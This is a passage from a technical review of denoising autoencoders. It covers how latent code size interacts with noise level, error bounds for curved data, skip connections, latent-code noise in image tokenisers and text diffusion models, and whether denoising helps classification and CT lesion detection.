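The factor $k/D$ matches the geometric argument, but the guarantee hardly applies to small images because it requires $32k\ln(2n_1\cdots n_L) \le D$. For a decoder with layers of 400 and 784 units, this means $427k \le 784$, which holds only for a one-dimensional code. The guarantee also assumes the input is pure noise, and a nonlinear network may treat a digit plus noise differently.

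Heckel and colleagues trained ordinary autoencoders on MNIST with codes of 10 and 20 numbers. They then discarded the encoders and denoised each image by searching for the code whose decoded image was closest to the noisy one. Without noise, the 10-number code had the larger error because it represented the digits less well. As the noise grew to about $\sigma = 0.09$ per pixel, its error rose only about half as fast as that of the 20-number code.

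An ordinary linear autoencoder trained on clean data keeps the $k$ directions of highest variance and drops the rest. With noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each direction, keeping a direction of variance $v$ adds $\sigma^2$ to the expected squared error and dropping it adds $v$, so the best code for denoising has one number for each direction with $v > \sigma^2$. If the variances are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, the best code has four numbers at $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ and seven at $\sigma^2 = 0.01$.

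A linear autoencoder trained to denoise shrinks each direction instead of keeping or dropping it whole. If a direction has signal variance $v$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the error is $v\sigma^2/(v+\sigma^2)$, which is always below $v$, the error from dropping the direction. With unlimited training data, a longer code therefore never hurts a linear denoiser, although the extra dimensions soon help very little. When a direction's signal variance is a tenth of the noise variance, the denoiser recovers only 9% of that signal variance.

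### An error bound for curved data

In *A Geometric Understanding of Denoising Autoencoder with Applications to Image Denoising*, Yan, Lai and Liao bound the error of a nonlinear denoising autoencoder trained on $n$ pairs of noisy and clean images. The clean images lie on a smooth $d$-dimensional surface in the space of $D$ pixels. They measure the noise by its total energy, $\sigma_{\text{tot}}^2 = D\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level per pixel. The expected squared error is at most

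$$C D^2 \ln^3\! D\,\frac{\ln^4 n}{n^{2/(d+2)}} \;+\; \frac{4}{(1-q)^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_{\text{tot}}^2}{D} \;+\; 12DB^2\exp\!\left[-\frac{D}{4}\left(\sqrt{\frac{2q^2\tau^2}{\sigma_{\text{tot}}^2}-1}-1\right)^2\right].$$

Here $B$ is the largest absolute pixel value, $\tau$ is a length called the reach, $q$ is any number between 0 and 1 for which $\sigma_{\text{tot}} < q\tau$, and $C$ does not depend on $n$ or $D$.

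The sample-size term accounts for the error from learning the surface from a limited number of images. Its exponent depends on the dimension of the surface, not on the number of pixels. With $d = 10$, halving $n^{-2/(d+2)}$ takes 64 times as many images. If $d$ were 784, the number of pixels, it would take $2^{393}$ times as many. The logarithms and constants are large, though. With $d = 10$, $\ln^4 n$ grows faster than $n^{1/6}$ until $n$ reaches about 26 billion, so the bound as stated rises with more data over any realistic range. It describes how the error eventually falls but gives no usable figure for a dataset such as MNIST.

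The tangential term contains $d\sigma_{\text{tot}}^2/D$, which equals the average energy of the noise along the surface. Its factor of 16 at $q = 1/2$ comes partly from loose steps in the proof and partly from curvature. If a point halfway between the centre and the edge of a circle of radius 1 moves sideways by 0.1, its nearest point on the circle moves by about 0.2, so projection can magnify the tangential noise.

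The exponential term accounts for noise that moves the image too far from the surface for projection to work. The reach $\tau$ is the largest distance from the surface within which every point has a single nearest point on it. A circle of radius 1 has a reach of 1, because its centre is equally far from every point on it. Tight folds and sheets that come close together make the reach small. In high dimensions the length of the noise barely varies from one draw to the next, so if its typical length is below $q\tau$, much longer draws are rare. With 784 pixels and $\sigma_{\text{tot}}$ at 90% of $q\tau$, the exponential is about 0.00015. At 100% it is 1, and the bound is useless.

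The theorem is also relevant to code length. A code of $d$ numbers may not be enough for a $d$-dimensional surface. For example, a continuous encoder with a single output must give some pair of opposite points on a circle the same code. Yan and colleagues cover the surface with overlapping patches and use $d+1$ numbers for each patch. The theorem applies to the network with the lowest possible training loss, which ordinary training may not find.

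If several surfaces cross, for instance one per digit class, the bound gains a term $8DB^2p_r$, where $p_r$ is the probability that a clean image lies within a distance $r$ of a crossing. For 784 pixels between 0 and 1, a probability of 1% adds 63, nearly as much as the total noise energy at $\sigma = 0.3$. More training images do not reduce this worst-case figure, but less noise does, because a smaller neighbourhood of the crossing is then ambiguous. Yan and colleagues illustrate the problem by adding two separate draws of very strong noise, about 0.71 per pixel, to one clean image of a 1. The same network reconstructed one noisy copy as a 1 and the other as a 7.

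### Experiments on shapes and images

Yan and colleagues tested the predicted exponent with ordinary fully connected autoencoders on simple shapes, using codes of $d+1$ numbers. For each shape, they measured the slope of the error against the number of training examples on logarithmic scales. The slope matched the prediction on a circle (−0.67) and a sphere (−0.50). On a three-dimensional sphere it was −0.48, against a prediction of −0.40.

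The agreement depends on Yan and colleagues' choice to divide the error by $\ln^4 n$ before fitting. They did so because that factor appears in their upper bound, but the actual error need not contain it. At $n = 10{,}000$, the division alone steepens the slope by 0.43. The experiments do show that shapes of the same dimension have similar slopes, and the division cannot produce that similarity.

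On two crossing line segments, the error was highest a short distance from the crossing. At the crossing itself the two lines share a point, so choosing the wrong line adds no error. Slightly further out, the lines are separate but still hard to tell apart under noise. As the amount of data grew, the error fell more slowly near the crossing (slope −0.59) than away from it (−0.67).

For real images the dimension of the surface is unknown, so Yan and colleagues estimated it from the slope. Their estimate of MNIST's effective dimension was 10.0 when the noise was about a third as long as the image vector, but 7.8 and 6.6 at two higher noise levels. For a set of face photographs, the estimate rose with noise, from 11.2 to 16.1. Adding noise does not change the dimension of the clean data, so these estimates are rough indications. They also omit the logarithmic correction to the error, which would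 lower the MNIST estimate of 10 to about 1.5. The evidence that MNIST's dimension is far below 784 is good, but 10 is only a rough figure.

Projection removes anything that lies off the learned surface, including real features. Yan and colleagues trained a denoising autoencoder on 4,000 scans of healthy retinas and applied it to diseased ones. A scan showing diabetic macular oedema, a swelling of the retina, had a larger error than a healthy scan in 85% of random pairs. For drusen, small deposits under the retina, the figure was 59%, little better than chance. They present the error as a way to detect disease, but computing it requires the clean scan, which a clinic with only a noisy scan would not have.

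### Code size on photographs of faces

Galperin and Köthe (2026), in *From Core to Detail*, trained separate autoencoders with codes of 10 to 500 numbers on CelebA faces. They shrank each photograph to 28 by 28 colour pixels (2,352 numbers) and added fresh noise of $\sigma = 0.05$ at every training step. They used a small network with about 9 million weights and a large one with about 122 million, and trained each once to reproduce the clean image and once to reproduce the noisy input.

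The table gives the mean squared error against the clean image on held-out faces, in units of $10^{-3}$. The noisy input has an error of 2.5. The last row is for an invertible network, which has as many code numbers as inputs. Galperin and Köthe rank its code numbers by importance after training and set all but the most important to zero.

| Network and target | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
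| Small, clean target | 11.95 | 7.98 | 4.76 | 3.17 | 2.02 | 1.65 |
| Small, noisy target | 11.96 | 7.98 | 4.76 | 3.17 | 2.03 | 1.61 |
| Large, clean target | 18.58 | 13.41 | 8.68 | 6.12 | 4.21 | 3.14 |
| Large, noisy target | 18.48 | 13.35 | 8.59 | 6.00 | 4.07 | 3.18 |
| Invertible network, cut after training | 14.66 | 9.40 | 4.96 | 3.00 | 1.77 | 0.99 |

Every network with a latent code of 100 numbers or fewer produced an image worse than the noisy photograph it was given. The noise was mild, and the short codes removed more detail than noise. The small autoencoder improved on its input only with codes of 200 or 500 numbers, and the large one never did.

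The target made almost no difference. With $r$ as the output, the loss against the noisy target is

$$\|r - (x+\varepsilon)\|^2 = \|r - x\|^2 - 2(r-x)\cdot\varepsilon + \|\varepsilon\|^2.$$

The last term does not depend on the network, and the middle term averages to zero if the output does not respond to the noise. Galperin and Köthe found that the code carried about 0.45% of the input noise with 10 numbers, 4% with 100 and at most 12% with 500. The first two shares are close to the code size divided by 2,352, as the geometric argument predicts. With 500 numbers, that ratio is 21%, so the network had learned to suppress some of the noise that the code could have carried.

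This result differs from that of Vincent and colleagues, who found that a clean target was essential. Their layers were wide enough to copy the input along with its noise, whereas a short code by itself prevents most copying. The difference matters because many datasets contain no clean images.

The large network overfitted. Its training error was three to seven times lower than its error on new faces, and it did worse than the small network at every code size. Fresh noise at every step stops a network memorising particular noisy copies, but does not add new faces. Shortening the code did not help either. Galperin and Köthe trained only one network per setting and did not report tuning weight decay, so the gap might narrow with more careful training.

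### Bias and variance when images are scarce

Ham, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Impact of Bottleneck Layers and Skip Connections*, explain how scarce data can make a shorter code better even for a network trained to denoise. They study a linear encoder and decoder trained on $n$ images with more pixels than images ($D > n$), where the clean images vary in only a few directions. Let $\alpha_i^2$ be the strength of direction $i$ in the training images relative to the training noise. For a code of $k$ numbers, the error on a new noisy image is approximately

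$$\text{lost signal} \;+\; \frac{\sigma^2}{1 - n/D}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\alpha_i^2}{1+\alpha_i^2}.$$

The bias is the lost signal, and the variance is the noise that gets through. A direction outside the code loses all of its energy, while a direction inside it loses a share $1/(1+\alpha_i^2)^2$. Each number added to the code lowers the bias and raises the variance. For example, adding a direction with $\alpha_i^2 = 9$ cuts its energy loss from 100% to 1% and adds $0.9\sigma^2/(1-n/D)$ of noise.

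The factor $1/(1-n/D)$ is 2 when there are half as many training images as pixels and 10 when there are nine-tenths as many. Adding images can therefore make this network worse, because its error peaks when the two numbers are nearly equal. The trained network contains the inverse of the matrix of noisy training images, and near the peak some singular values of that matrix are almost zero. Dividing by them produces very large weights, which amplify the noise in new images. The short code of a denoising autoencoder restricts the directions of the output but leaves this inverse intact, whereas principal component analysis discards the tiny singular values by first projecting the noisy data onto its main directions. The peak therefore remains even with a very short code, though a shorter code lowers it. Tests on CIFAR-10 photographs matched the formula.

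This peak probably matters less in ordinary practice, because the analysis uses one fixed noisy copy of each image and almost no weight decay. Drawing fresh noise at every step acts like weight decay in a linear network, which keeps the near-zero singular values from causing problems. The risk is greatest for datasets of real noisy and clean pairs, where fresh noise isn't available.

### Skip connections around the code

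With a skip connection, the code only has to describe the correction to the input. Ham and colleagues find that the connection flattens the peak, because the part of the variance that grows near $n = D$ is smaller by a further factor of $D$. They attribute this to the encoder and decoder being trained to predict the noise instead of the image, since noise aligns only weakly with the directions that cause the very large weights. They prove this weak alignment only for a simplified model with a single signal direction.

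A skip connection that passes on the whole input at full strength is a serious drawback when the code is short. The largest term in the error is the total noise energy times $1 - k/D$, where $k$ is the code length and $D$ is the input dimension. With a 784-dimensional input, a code of 10 numbers can cancel the noise in only 10 directions, so 98.7% of the noise remains. Without the skip connection, the same code would block 98.7% of it.

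Cui and Zdeborová had already analysed a design that avoids this, in which training also sets the strength of the skip connection. Suppose the data form clusters with a variance of 0.09 per pixel inside each cluster, and a quarter of the variance scale is noise ($\Delta = 0.25$). A code of one number can tell the clusters apart but loses the variation inside them. Cui and Zdeborová's formulas give an error of about 0.090 per pixel without the skip connection and 0.071 with it. As the noise goes to zero, the error with the skip connection also goes to zero, while the error without it stays at 0.090.

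The same contrast appeared on MNIST, with networks trained on 1s and 7s. The network without a skip connection removed the background noise completely but returned something close to the average 7, losing the original's horizontal bar. Scaling the input alone kept the bar but left a blurred picture with poor contrast. The full network kept the bar and sharpened the digit.

Cui and Zdeborová also found overfitting, this time at high noise levels. With as many images as pixels, the full network did worse than scaling the input alone, which it could have matched by setting its other weights to zero. Stronger weight decay reduced the problem, and with eight times as many images as pixels the network came close to the best possible error. They derived the formulas with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, but simulations agreed closely. Their networks use the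 same weights in the encoder and decoder. Ham and colleagues remove this restriction, but their model is linear.

### Choosing the code size for a noise level

Most people choose a code size without considering noise. According to *Training-Free Bottleneck Width Planning for Convolutional Autoencoders* (2026), they follow a convention or train networks of several sizes until the reconstruction is good enough. *Deep Learning application for stellar parameters determination* (2024), for example, chose a code of 10 numbers because it was the smallest with a reconstruction error below 0.5%, then used the network to denoise stellar spectra. A code chosen this way loses little detail, but the best size for very noisy spectra could well be smaller.

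A better starting point is the number of directions in which the clean data's variance exceeds $\sigma^2$. Galperin and Köthe tested this count on artificial data with 32 known directions, where their invertible network found the right number to within about one on average. For their face images at $\sigma = 0.05$, the count is 657 out of 2,352, which fits with the autoencoder's error still falling at a code size of 500.

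With only noisy data, the measured variance includes the noise, so the threshold becomes $2\sigma^2$ if there are many images. With few images, the measured directions are also inaccurate, so the threshold should be higher. Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, derived the best cut-off for denoising a square data matrix, which has as many images as pixels. Their method keeps singular values above $2.309\sqrt{D}\,\sigma$, which corresponds to a measured variance of $5.3\sigma^2$.

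The count is exact only for linear networks. A nonlinear encoder can follow a curved surface with fewer numbers, though it generally needs at least as many as the surface has dimensions. A convolutional code needs more numbers than the count, because it stores a separate set for each position in the image. The count is therefore a starting point, and choosing the final size requires training networks with several code sizes and comparing their errors on held-out noisy images with the error of the noisy input.

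The break-even size falls quickly as the noise grows. On the faces at $\sigma = 0.05$, the small autoencoder needed a code of between 100 and 200 numbers to improve on its input. At $\sigma = 0.1$ the input error would be four times larger, 10 in the units of the table. If the autoencoder's errors stayed roughly the same, as they should when so little noise enters the code, 20 numbers would be enough. A larger code would still be better, but a designer who needs a compact code loses much less by choosing one when the data are noisy.

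If a classifier will use the code, the best size may differ again. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) finds that this size depends on the signal-to-noise ratio and on how well the task aligns with the structure of the data. The size its theory predicts differed from the best size in experiments by an average of 7.2% for linear autoencoders and 15.8% for nonlinear ones.

There is little reason to use a short code if only the cleaned image matters. Galperin and Köthe also denoised the faces with their full invertible network, moving each noisy image one step along the estimated score, and got a lower error than with any code size they tried.

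## Does adding noise to the latent code help?

A short code limits how much noise can get through because it has few numbers. Adding noise to the code during training also limits it, without removing any numbers, because the decoder can't rely on their exact values. The program encodes a clean image, adds random noise to the code, and trains the network to rebuild the clean image from the result. People mostly use this method to prepare codes for image and text generators, which make small errors in the codes they produce. A noisy photograph is a different problem because the noise passes through the encoder first.

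### Code noise penalises the decoder

Let $z = f(x)$ be the code of a clean image and $\eta$ Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ on each code number. The Taylor expansion used earlier for input noise also works here, with the decoder $g$ in place of the whole network:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(z+\eta)-x\|^2 \approx \|g(z)-x\|^2 + s^2\|J_g\|_F^2 + s^2\sum_k e_k\,\Delta g_k.$$

Here $J_g$ is the decoder's Jacobian, and the last term is the curvature term again, which is small when the residuals $e_k$ are small.

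The penalty does not include the encoder Jacobian $J$, although $J$ largely determines what happens to a noisy input. Small input noise $\varepsilon$ moves the code by $J\varepsilon$ and the output by $J_gJ\varepsilon$, so a small decoder Jacobian $J_g$ does not help if $J$ is correspondingly large.

The two-pixel encoder that blends neighbouring pixels needs a decoder with weights of 3 and −2 to invert it, so code noise adds $26s^2$ to the error. Multiplying the code by 10 in the encoder and dividing by 10 in the decoder reduces this a hundredfold, to $0.26s^2$. If the encoder and decoder simply copy their inputs, code noise adds $2s^2$. Yet all three networks return a noisy image with its original noise unchanged.

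### Why the codes spread apart

If the decoder's output changes only slowly with the code, two different images need codes that are far apart. Suppose we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ to the codes of two equally likely images. If the codes are $2s$ apart, the noisy code of one image is closer to the other image's code in 16% of draws, and the decoder's best output is often a blend of the two images. If they are $6s$ apart, the noisy code is closer to the wrong image's code in only about 0.1% of draws.

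The loss determines which codes have to separate. Under squared error, blending two similar images costs little, so their codes can stay close. Meshchaninov, Shabalin and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model*, make this argument for text. Their encoder reshapes the internal activations of GPT-2, an older language model, into codes for a diffusion model. With noise on the codes, a loss that demands the exact words forces even near-synonymous passages apart, while a squared error on the GPT-2 activations does not. The squared error led to much better generated text, with a Mauve score of 81.7 against 15.1. (Mauve measures how closely generated text resembles real text as a whole, on a scale up to 100.)

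### What stops the encoder from scaling up

Multiplying every code by 10 makes fixed noise almost harmless because it spreads the codes apart, but it doesn't organise them any better. Training therefore has to limit the scale of the codes. In a variational autoencoder, the KL penalty does this. *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* includes a very weak KL penalty to control scale, because a diffusion model's noise schedule assumes codes of a known scale.

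Meshchaninov and colleagues control the code's scale with the diffusion model itself, which they train together with the encoder and decoder. Its squared error grows with the square of the code's scale, so minimising that error shrinks the codes, while minimising the reconstruction loss enlarges them. When both losses acted on the encoder from the start, the codes shrank before they held much information, and the Mauve score was 0.4. Phasing in the diffusion loss over the first 50,000 steps raised the score to 67.0.

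They also varied the code noise, using passages of 128 tokens (words or word pieces) from the web. Perplexity measures how unlikely the generated text is according to another language model, and entropy measures how varied the text's words are.

| Noise on the code | Perplexity | Mauve | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 702.2 | 0.6 | 3.58 |
| 0.5 | 288.9 | 3.3 | 4.23 |
| 1 | 98.5 | 81.7 | 4.23 |
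| 2 | 74.2 | 87.3 | 4.24 |
| 3 | 66.3 | 89.1 | 4.25 |
| 4 | 38.1 | 0.4 | 2.19 |
| Real text | 25.7 | 100 | 4.27 |

Adding more noise to the latent code helped up to a noise level of 3. At 4, the diffusion loss kept the codes too small to distinguish from the noise, and the model produced repetitive text, which has low perplexity because it is easy to predict.

Adding noise to the code was not enough on its own. Meshchaninov and colleagues trained the same autoencoder with noise of 3 but without the diffusion loss, froze it, and then trained a diffusion model on its codes. The Mauve score was 34.0, no better than the 36.6 they got by using GPT-2's activations directly. This may be because the autoencoder's reconstruction loss did not penalise larger codes. Joint training also changes the code in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of scale.

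### Heavy noise in image tokenisers

Many image generators produce a code, which a decoder then turns into a picture. The autoencoder that supplies the codes is called a tokeniser. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Denoising Makes Good Tokenizers*, reasoned that a generator learns to recover clean codes from corrupted ones, so the tokeniser should produce codes that are easy to recover. Their tokeniser, l-DeTok, divides a 256 by 256 image into 256 patches and gives each patch 16 numbers. During training it replaces the code $z$ with

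$$z' = (1-\tau)\,z + \tau\gamma\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise of variance 1, $\gamma$ sets its strength, and $\tau$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 3$ and codes of variance 1, the noise is stronger than the signal in three quarters of draws.

Mixing the code with noise worked better than adding noise to it. If an encoder makes its codes ten times larger, added noise of strength up to 1 never exceeds a tenth of the code's spread. With mixing at $\gamma = 1$, the noise still exceeds the signal in about 9% of draws for these larger codes, because mixing shrinks the code toward zero as $\tau$ approaches 1. A very weak KL penalty also discourages large codes.

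Yang and colleagues tested the codes by training generators on them. SiT refines a whole code at once, as a diffusion model does, while MAR fills it in part by part. Without noise, FID (lower is better) was 6.97 for SiT and 3.31 for MAR. Code noise at $\gamma = 3$ reduced these to 5.56 and 2.77, and every noise strength they tried was better than none. Drawing high values of $\tau$ more often reduced FID slightly further, to 5.44 for SiT and 2.58 for MAR.

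The tokeniser can also hide a random share of the image patches from the encoder. On its own, this masking helped most when the maximum share was 70% to 90%. Combined with code noise, it improved MAR from 2.77 to 2.65 but made almost no difference to SiT.

Yang and colleagues then trained a larger version for longer, with both kinds of corruption, and compared it with earlier tokenisers. SD-VAE and SD3-VAE come from two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, and MAR-VAE is MAR's original tokeniser. VA-VAE, MAETok and the last version of l-DeTok in the table also learn to match features from pretrained vision models.

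| Tokeniser | FID of reconstructions | FID with MAR | FID with SiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD-VAE | 0.61 | 4.64 | 7.66 |
| SD3-VAE | 0.21 | 6.46 | 9.57 |
| MAR-VAE | 0.53 | 3.71 | 6.26 |
| VA-VAE | 0.28 | 16.66 | 4.33 |
| MAETok | 0.48 | 6.99 | 4.77 |
| l-DeTok | 0.68 | 2.43 | 5.13 |
| l-DeTok with pretrained features | 0.85 | 2.52 | 3.40 |

The two versions of l-DeTok have the worst reconstructions in the table and the best results with MAR. Noise blurs fine differences between codes, which loses some detail but makes the codes easier for a generator to learn.

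The fairest comparison is with Yang and colleagues' own tokeniser trained without corruption. It scored 3.65 with MAR and 7.08 with SiT, no better overall than MAR-VAE, so the new architecture does not explain the improvement. The gain depended on code length. In a variant that compresses the whole image into a short sequence of tokens, noise made MAR slightly worse with 32 tokens (5.22 to 5.51) and better with 128 (3.92 to 3.14). A short code probably has little room for the redundancy that would protect it from noise.

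### A better encoder or a more tolerant decoder?

Adding noise to the codes could help a generator by changing the codes or by teaching the decoder to tolerate the generator's errors. Yang and colleagues trained only MAR-VAE's decoder on noisy codes, which made FID worse by 0.1 to 0.3. They also trained l-DeTok's decoder for another 100 rounds on clean codes. It became worse at removing code noise, but FID improved from 1.61 to 1.55 with a smaller MAR model and from 1.43 to 1.35 with a larger one. In these tokenisers, then, most of the benefit came from the encoder.

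However, training the decoder alone does help when it is very sensitive to noise. In *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) built an autoencoder called LV-RAE. It uses the features of DINOv3, a pretrained vision model, and a small extra encoder adds the colour and texture that those features lack. Each patch of 16 by 16 colour pixels, or 768 values, gets a code of 768 numbers, so the code is no shorter than the image. Reconstructions from clean codes were very accurate (32.32 dB), but adding noise of 0.1 to the code reduced their accuracy to 17.72 dB.

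Liu and colleagues attribute this to directions in the code space that real codes never use. Training without noise does not teach the decoder to ignore those directions, and a long code has many of them. To illustrate this, they placed two-dimensional data in a space of up to 128 dimensions and built a decoder that also responds to the unused directions. The stronger that response, the more distorted the generated shapes became. Because they built the toy decoder's sensitivity in by hand, the experiment shows that such sensitivity is enough to distort the output, but not that LV-RAE's decoder has it.

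Their remedy is to fine-tune the decoder on noisy codes. The table gives PSNR in decibels on held-out photographs.

| Decoder training | Clean code | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.32 | 17.72 | 13.68 |
| Noise fixed at 0.1 | 25.45 | 23.56 | 19.98 |
| Noise random from 0 to 0.2 | 30.91 | 23.78 | 21.61 |

Random noise levels work better than a fixed level. The decoder fine-tuned with random levels lost 1.4 dB on clean codes, whereas the one fine-tuned with a fixed level lost 6.9 dB and was no better even at the level it was trained on. Liu and colleagues suggest that the fixed-noise decoder stops using fine detail in the code. It also never received a clean code during fine-tuning, and because noise of 0.1 over 768 numbers always has a length of about 2.8, clean codes lie outside the range it was trained on. Yang and colleagues had a similar problem with tokenisers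 that always hid the same share of patches, and had to fine-tune the decoder on complete images.

Liu and colleagues also add a little noise to each generated code just before decoding it. The decoder has learned to smooth more when its input is noisier, and smoothing hides the generator's mistakes. Image quality improved up to a noise level of about 0.08, then got slightly worse because the smoothing also removed real detail. Without guidance, LV-RAE's best FID was 2.42, compared with 2.17 for VA-VAE (lower is better). With guidance, which steers sampling more strongly towards the requested kind of picture, it was 1.82, compared with 1.35.

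The two studies seem to disagree about whether training only the decoder is worthwhile, probably because their codes differ. MAR-VAE uses 16 numbers per patch and LV-RAE uses 768, so MAR-VAE has far fewer unused directions.

### Redundancy in text codes

Text makes it easier to see what a noisy code can hold, because a decoded word is either right or wrong. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compresses four tokens into one vector, so that a language model can predict them in one step. A vector of ten numbers was enough to recover over 99.9% of tokens. But Shao and colleagues found it practically impossible to train a language model on these vectors, because a tiny error in a vector could make it decode to unrelated words.

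After a switch to a 128-number code and variational training, with 15% of the code numbers and 15% of the input tokens randomly dropped, the encoder learned to add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.3 to each code number. The decoder still recovered over 99.9% of tokens.

The larger code can tolerate more noise because it needs to store less information in each number. A token carries at most 15 to 18 bits, so four tokens need at most about 70. If each code number has a total variance of 1, as the variational prior encourages, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 leaves room for $\log_2(1/0.3) \approx 1.7$ bits per number. This gives the larger code about 220 bits in all, roughly three times what the tokens need. The ten-number code would have to carry up to seven bits in each number, so it could tolerate noise with a standard deviation of only about 0.01.

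Only some forms of noise helped. Shao and colleagues trained the same small language model on different versions of the code and scored its predictions with BrierLM, where higher is better. Plain reconstruction training scored 3.99. The ordinary variational penalty reduced this to 3.48, because 71 of the 128 code numbers collapsed to pure noise. A minimum penalty for each number, which removes the incentive to collapse, raised the score to 4.13, and adding both kinds of dropping raised it to 4.70.

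### Discrete and holographic codes

A vector-quantised autoencoder (VQ-VAE) gets its redundancy from a codebook, a learned list of allowed vectors. The model replaces each vector from the encoder with the nearest entry. If noise is then added to that entry but is too weak to push it closer to another one, repeating the lookup removes the noise completely.

This protection drops sharply as the noise grows. With a codebook of 512 unrelated entries of 64 numbers each, the lookup picks a wrong entry only a few times in a million when noise and signal have equal power (0 dB). The error rate rises to about two thirds when the noise has ten times the power of the signal (−10 dB).

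Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad (2026), in *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations*, compared the noise tolerance of five kinds of code. A holographic code stores several items in one vector by combining each item with its own fixed random vector through circular convolution, then adding the results. Applying an approximate inverse of one of the random vectors recovers its item, plus some interference from the others. Their network stores nine items in 512 numbers and matches each recovered item to one of 512 codebook entries.

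One study added Gaussian noise to the codes at signal-to-noise ratios from +20 to −20 dB and compared the decoded images with the originals. Because the noise level was relative to the power of the code, no network could gain an advantage by scaling up its code. The images were computer-rendered or staged scenes that vary in a few known ways, such as an object's shape and colour. The holographic code and the VQ-VAE kept much higher PSNR than the other three codes, with the holographic code slightly ahead.

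Two of the three weaker codes came from variational autoencoders, so training with noise on the code gave less protection here than a codebook. The third, QLAE, also uses discrete values, so discreteness alone does not explain the result. QLAE rounds each number separately, whereas a codebook lookup matches a whole vector at once, so the noise partly averages out. The holographic code may also have benefited from being much longer than the codes of a typical variational autoencoder.

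The drawback is reduced capacity. Nine choices from 512 entries amount to 81 bits, which is plenty for a simple scene but very little for a photograph.

### When the noise is in the input

These experiments with generators and noisy codes do not measure what happens when the input photograph is noisy. l-DeTok comes closest by hiding patches, which trains the encoder on incomplete images. But the encoder's input shows which patches are missing, and the patches it receives are clean.

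A decoder that tolerates noise added to the code may not handle input noise as well. The encoder turns input noise $\varepsilon$ into $J\varepsilon$, which lies mostly along the directions to which the encoder is most sensitive. These directions tend to carry picture content, so the decoder may render some of the noise as real detail, even if it ignores random errors in the code.

Code noise can still help indirectly if something limits the code's scale, because the encoder then cannot store everything. Suppose each direction of the earlier data, with variances of 4 and 0.01, has its own code number, and the two code numbers have a total variance of 2. With code noise of variance 0.25, the best linear encoder uses all of this variance for the first direction and drops the second. On inputs with noise of $\sigma = 0.5$, the error is then 0.257, close to the best denoiser's 0.245. With code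 noise of variance 0.01, the network keeps 90% of the second direction and the error is 0.448, little better than the 0.50 from copying the input. Without a limit on scale, even strong code noise leaves the error near 0.50, because the encoder can scale up both code numbers.

In real networks, Camuto and colleagues found that wider code distributions made variational autoencoders more robust to noisy digits. The KL penalty limited the scale of the codes in those networks.

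## Do robust codes improve classification and other downstream tasks?

People often denoise an image or signal because a program will use the result, for example to find seizures in a brain recording. Better denoising does not guarantee that the program will do better, and the program may even do worse, depending on what the denoiser removes and how well the program handles the noise without it.

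### Processing cannot add information

Let $y$ be the label of an image, $\tilde{x}$ the noisy image, and $z$ anything computed from $\tilde{x}$ alone, such as a code or a reconstruction. The data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, is

$$I(z; y) \le I(\tilde{x}; y),$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A denoiser can therefore keep or lose what the noisy image reveals about the label, but never add to it. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove the matching result for accuracy with two classes. The best possible classifier for $z$ makes at least as many errors as the best possible classifier for $\tilde{x}$.

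A denoiser trained on thousands of clean images can't help the best possible classifier, which by definition knows the exact probability of every combination of image and label, and so already knows what clean images look like. Denoising can help real classifiers because they lack this knowledge.

### Faint details

Squared error depends on how large a detail is, not on whether it matters for the task. In the earlier example with variances 4 and 0.01, suppose that two classes differ only in the low-variance direction, where one class has the value 0.1 and the other −0.1. With noise of $\sigma = 0.5$, the best classifier for the noisy input is right 58% of the time. The ideal denoiser shrinks this direction to 4% of its size, but a classifier trained on the output could scale it back up and still reach 58%. If an autoencoder drops the direction, accuracy falls to 50%, which is chance. Dropping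 it raises the total squared error only from 0.2449 to 0.2453, a difference of less than 0.01 dB, so training on squared error barely penalises a network for losing the detail the classifier needs.

*One Step Is Optimal* (Sereda and Jha, 2026) compares image quality with lesion detection on low-dose CT scans, which expose patients to less radiation but are noisier. Neural denoisers trained on pairs of low-dose and full-dose scans raised the PSNR by about 4 dB. To test detection, Sereda and Jha added small artificial lesions to the noisy scans and measured how well a standard mathematical observer could detect them. The observer linearly combines ten measurements around a possible lesion into a score. Its detectability index, $d'$, is the difference between its average scores with and without a lesion, in standard deviations.

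For the brightest lesions, which were 160 Hounsfield units (the unit of CT brightness) above their surroundings, $d'$ fell in all 27 runs, by an average of 7% to 8%. The runs covered three networks, three training methods and three random seeds. For lesions at 40 and 80 units, the networks trained on full-dose scans raised $d'$ by about 2%.

The 7% drop in $d'$ at 160 units has little effect on detection. Assuming normally distributed scores, an observer with the original $d'$ of 6.06 would pick the scan with the lesion out of a pair more than 99.99% of the time, and this remains true after denoising. At 40 units, where detection is difficult, the same calculation gives 85.7% before denoising and 86.3% after it. The 4 dB gain in PSNR therefore made almost no practical difference to this observer. There was little room for improvement, because even the full-dose scans had a $d'$ only 2% higher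 than the noisy ones. A linear observer fitted to the noise already averages much of it out, whereas a radiologist might benefit more from a cleaner image.

### Why denoising can still help

A real classifier has to learn from a limited number of labelled examples, and noise makes that harder. Turgeman and Tirer analysed a simple case in which each class is a round Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions. The classifier averages $N$ labelled examples of each class to estimate the centres of the clouds, then assigns a new point to the nearer centre. Let $m$ be half the distance between the true centres, divided by the standard deviation of the clouds. The probability of error is approximately

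$$Q\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{N}\left(1 + \frac{d}{2m^2}\right) + \frac{d}{4m^2N^2}}}\right),$$

where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian number exceeds $t$. With unlimited labels this becomes $Q(m)$, the lowest error possible. With fewer labels, each of the $d$ dimensions adds some error to the estimated centres.

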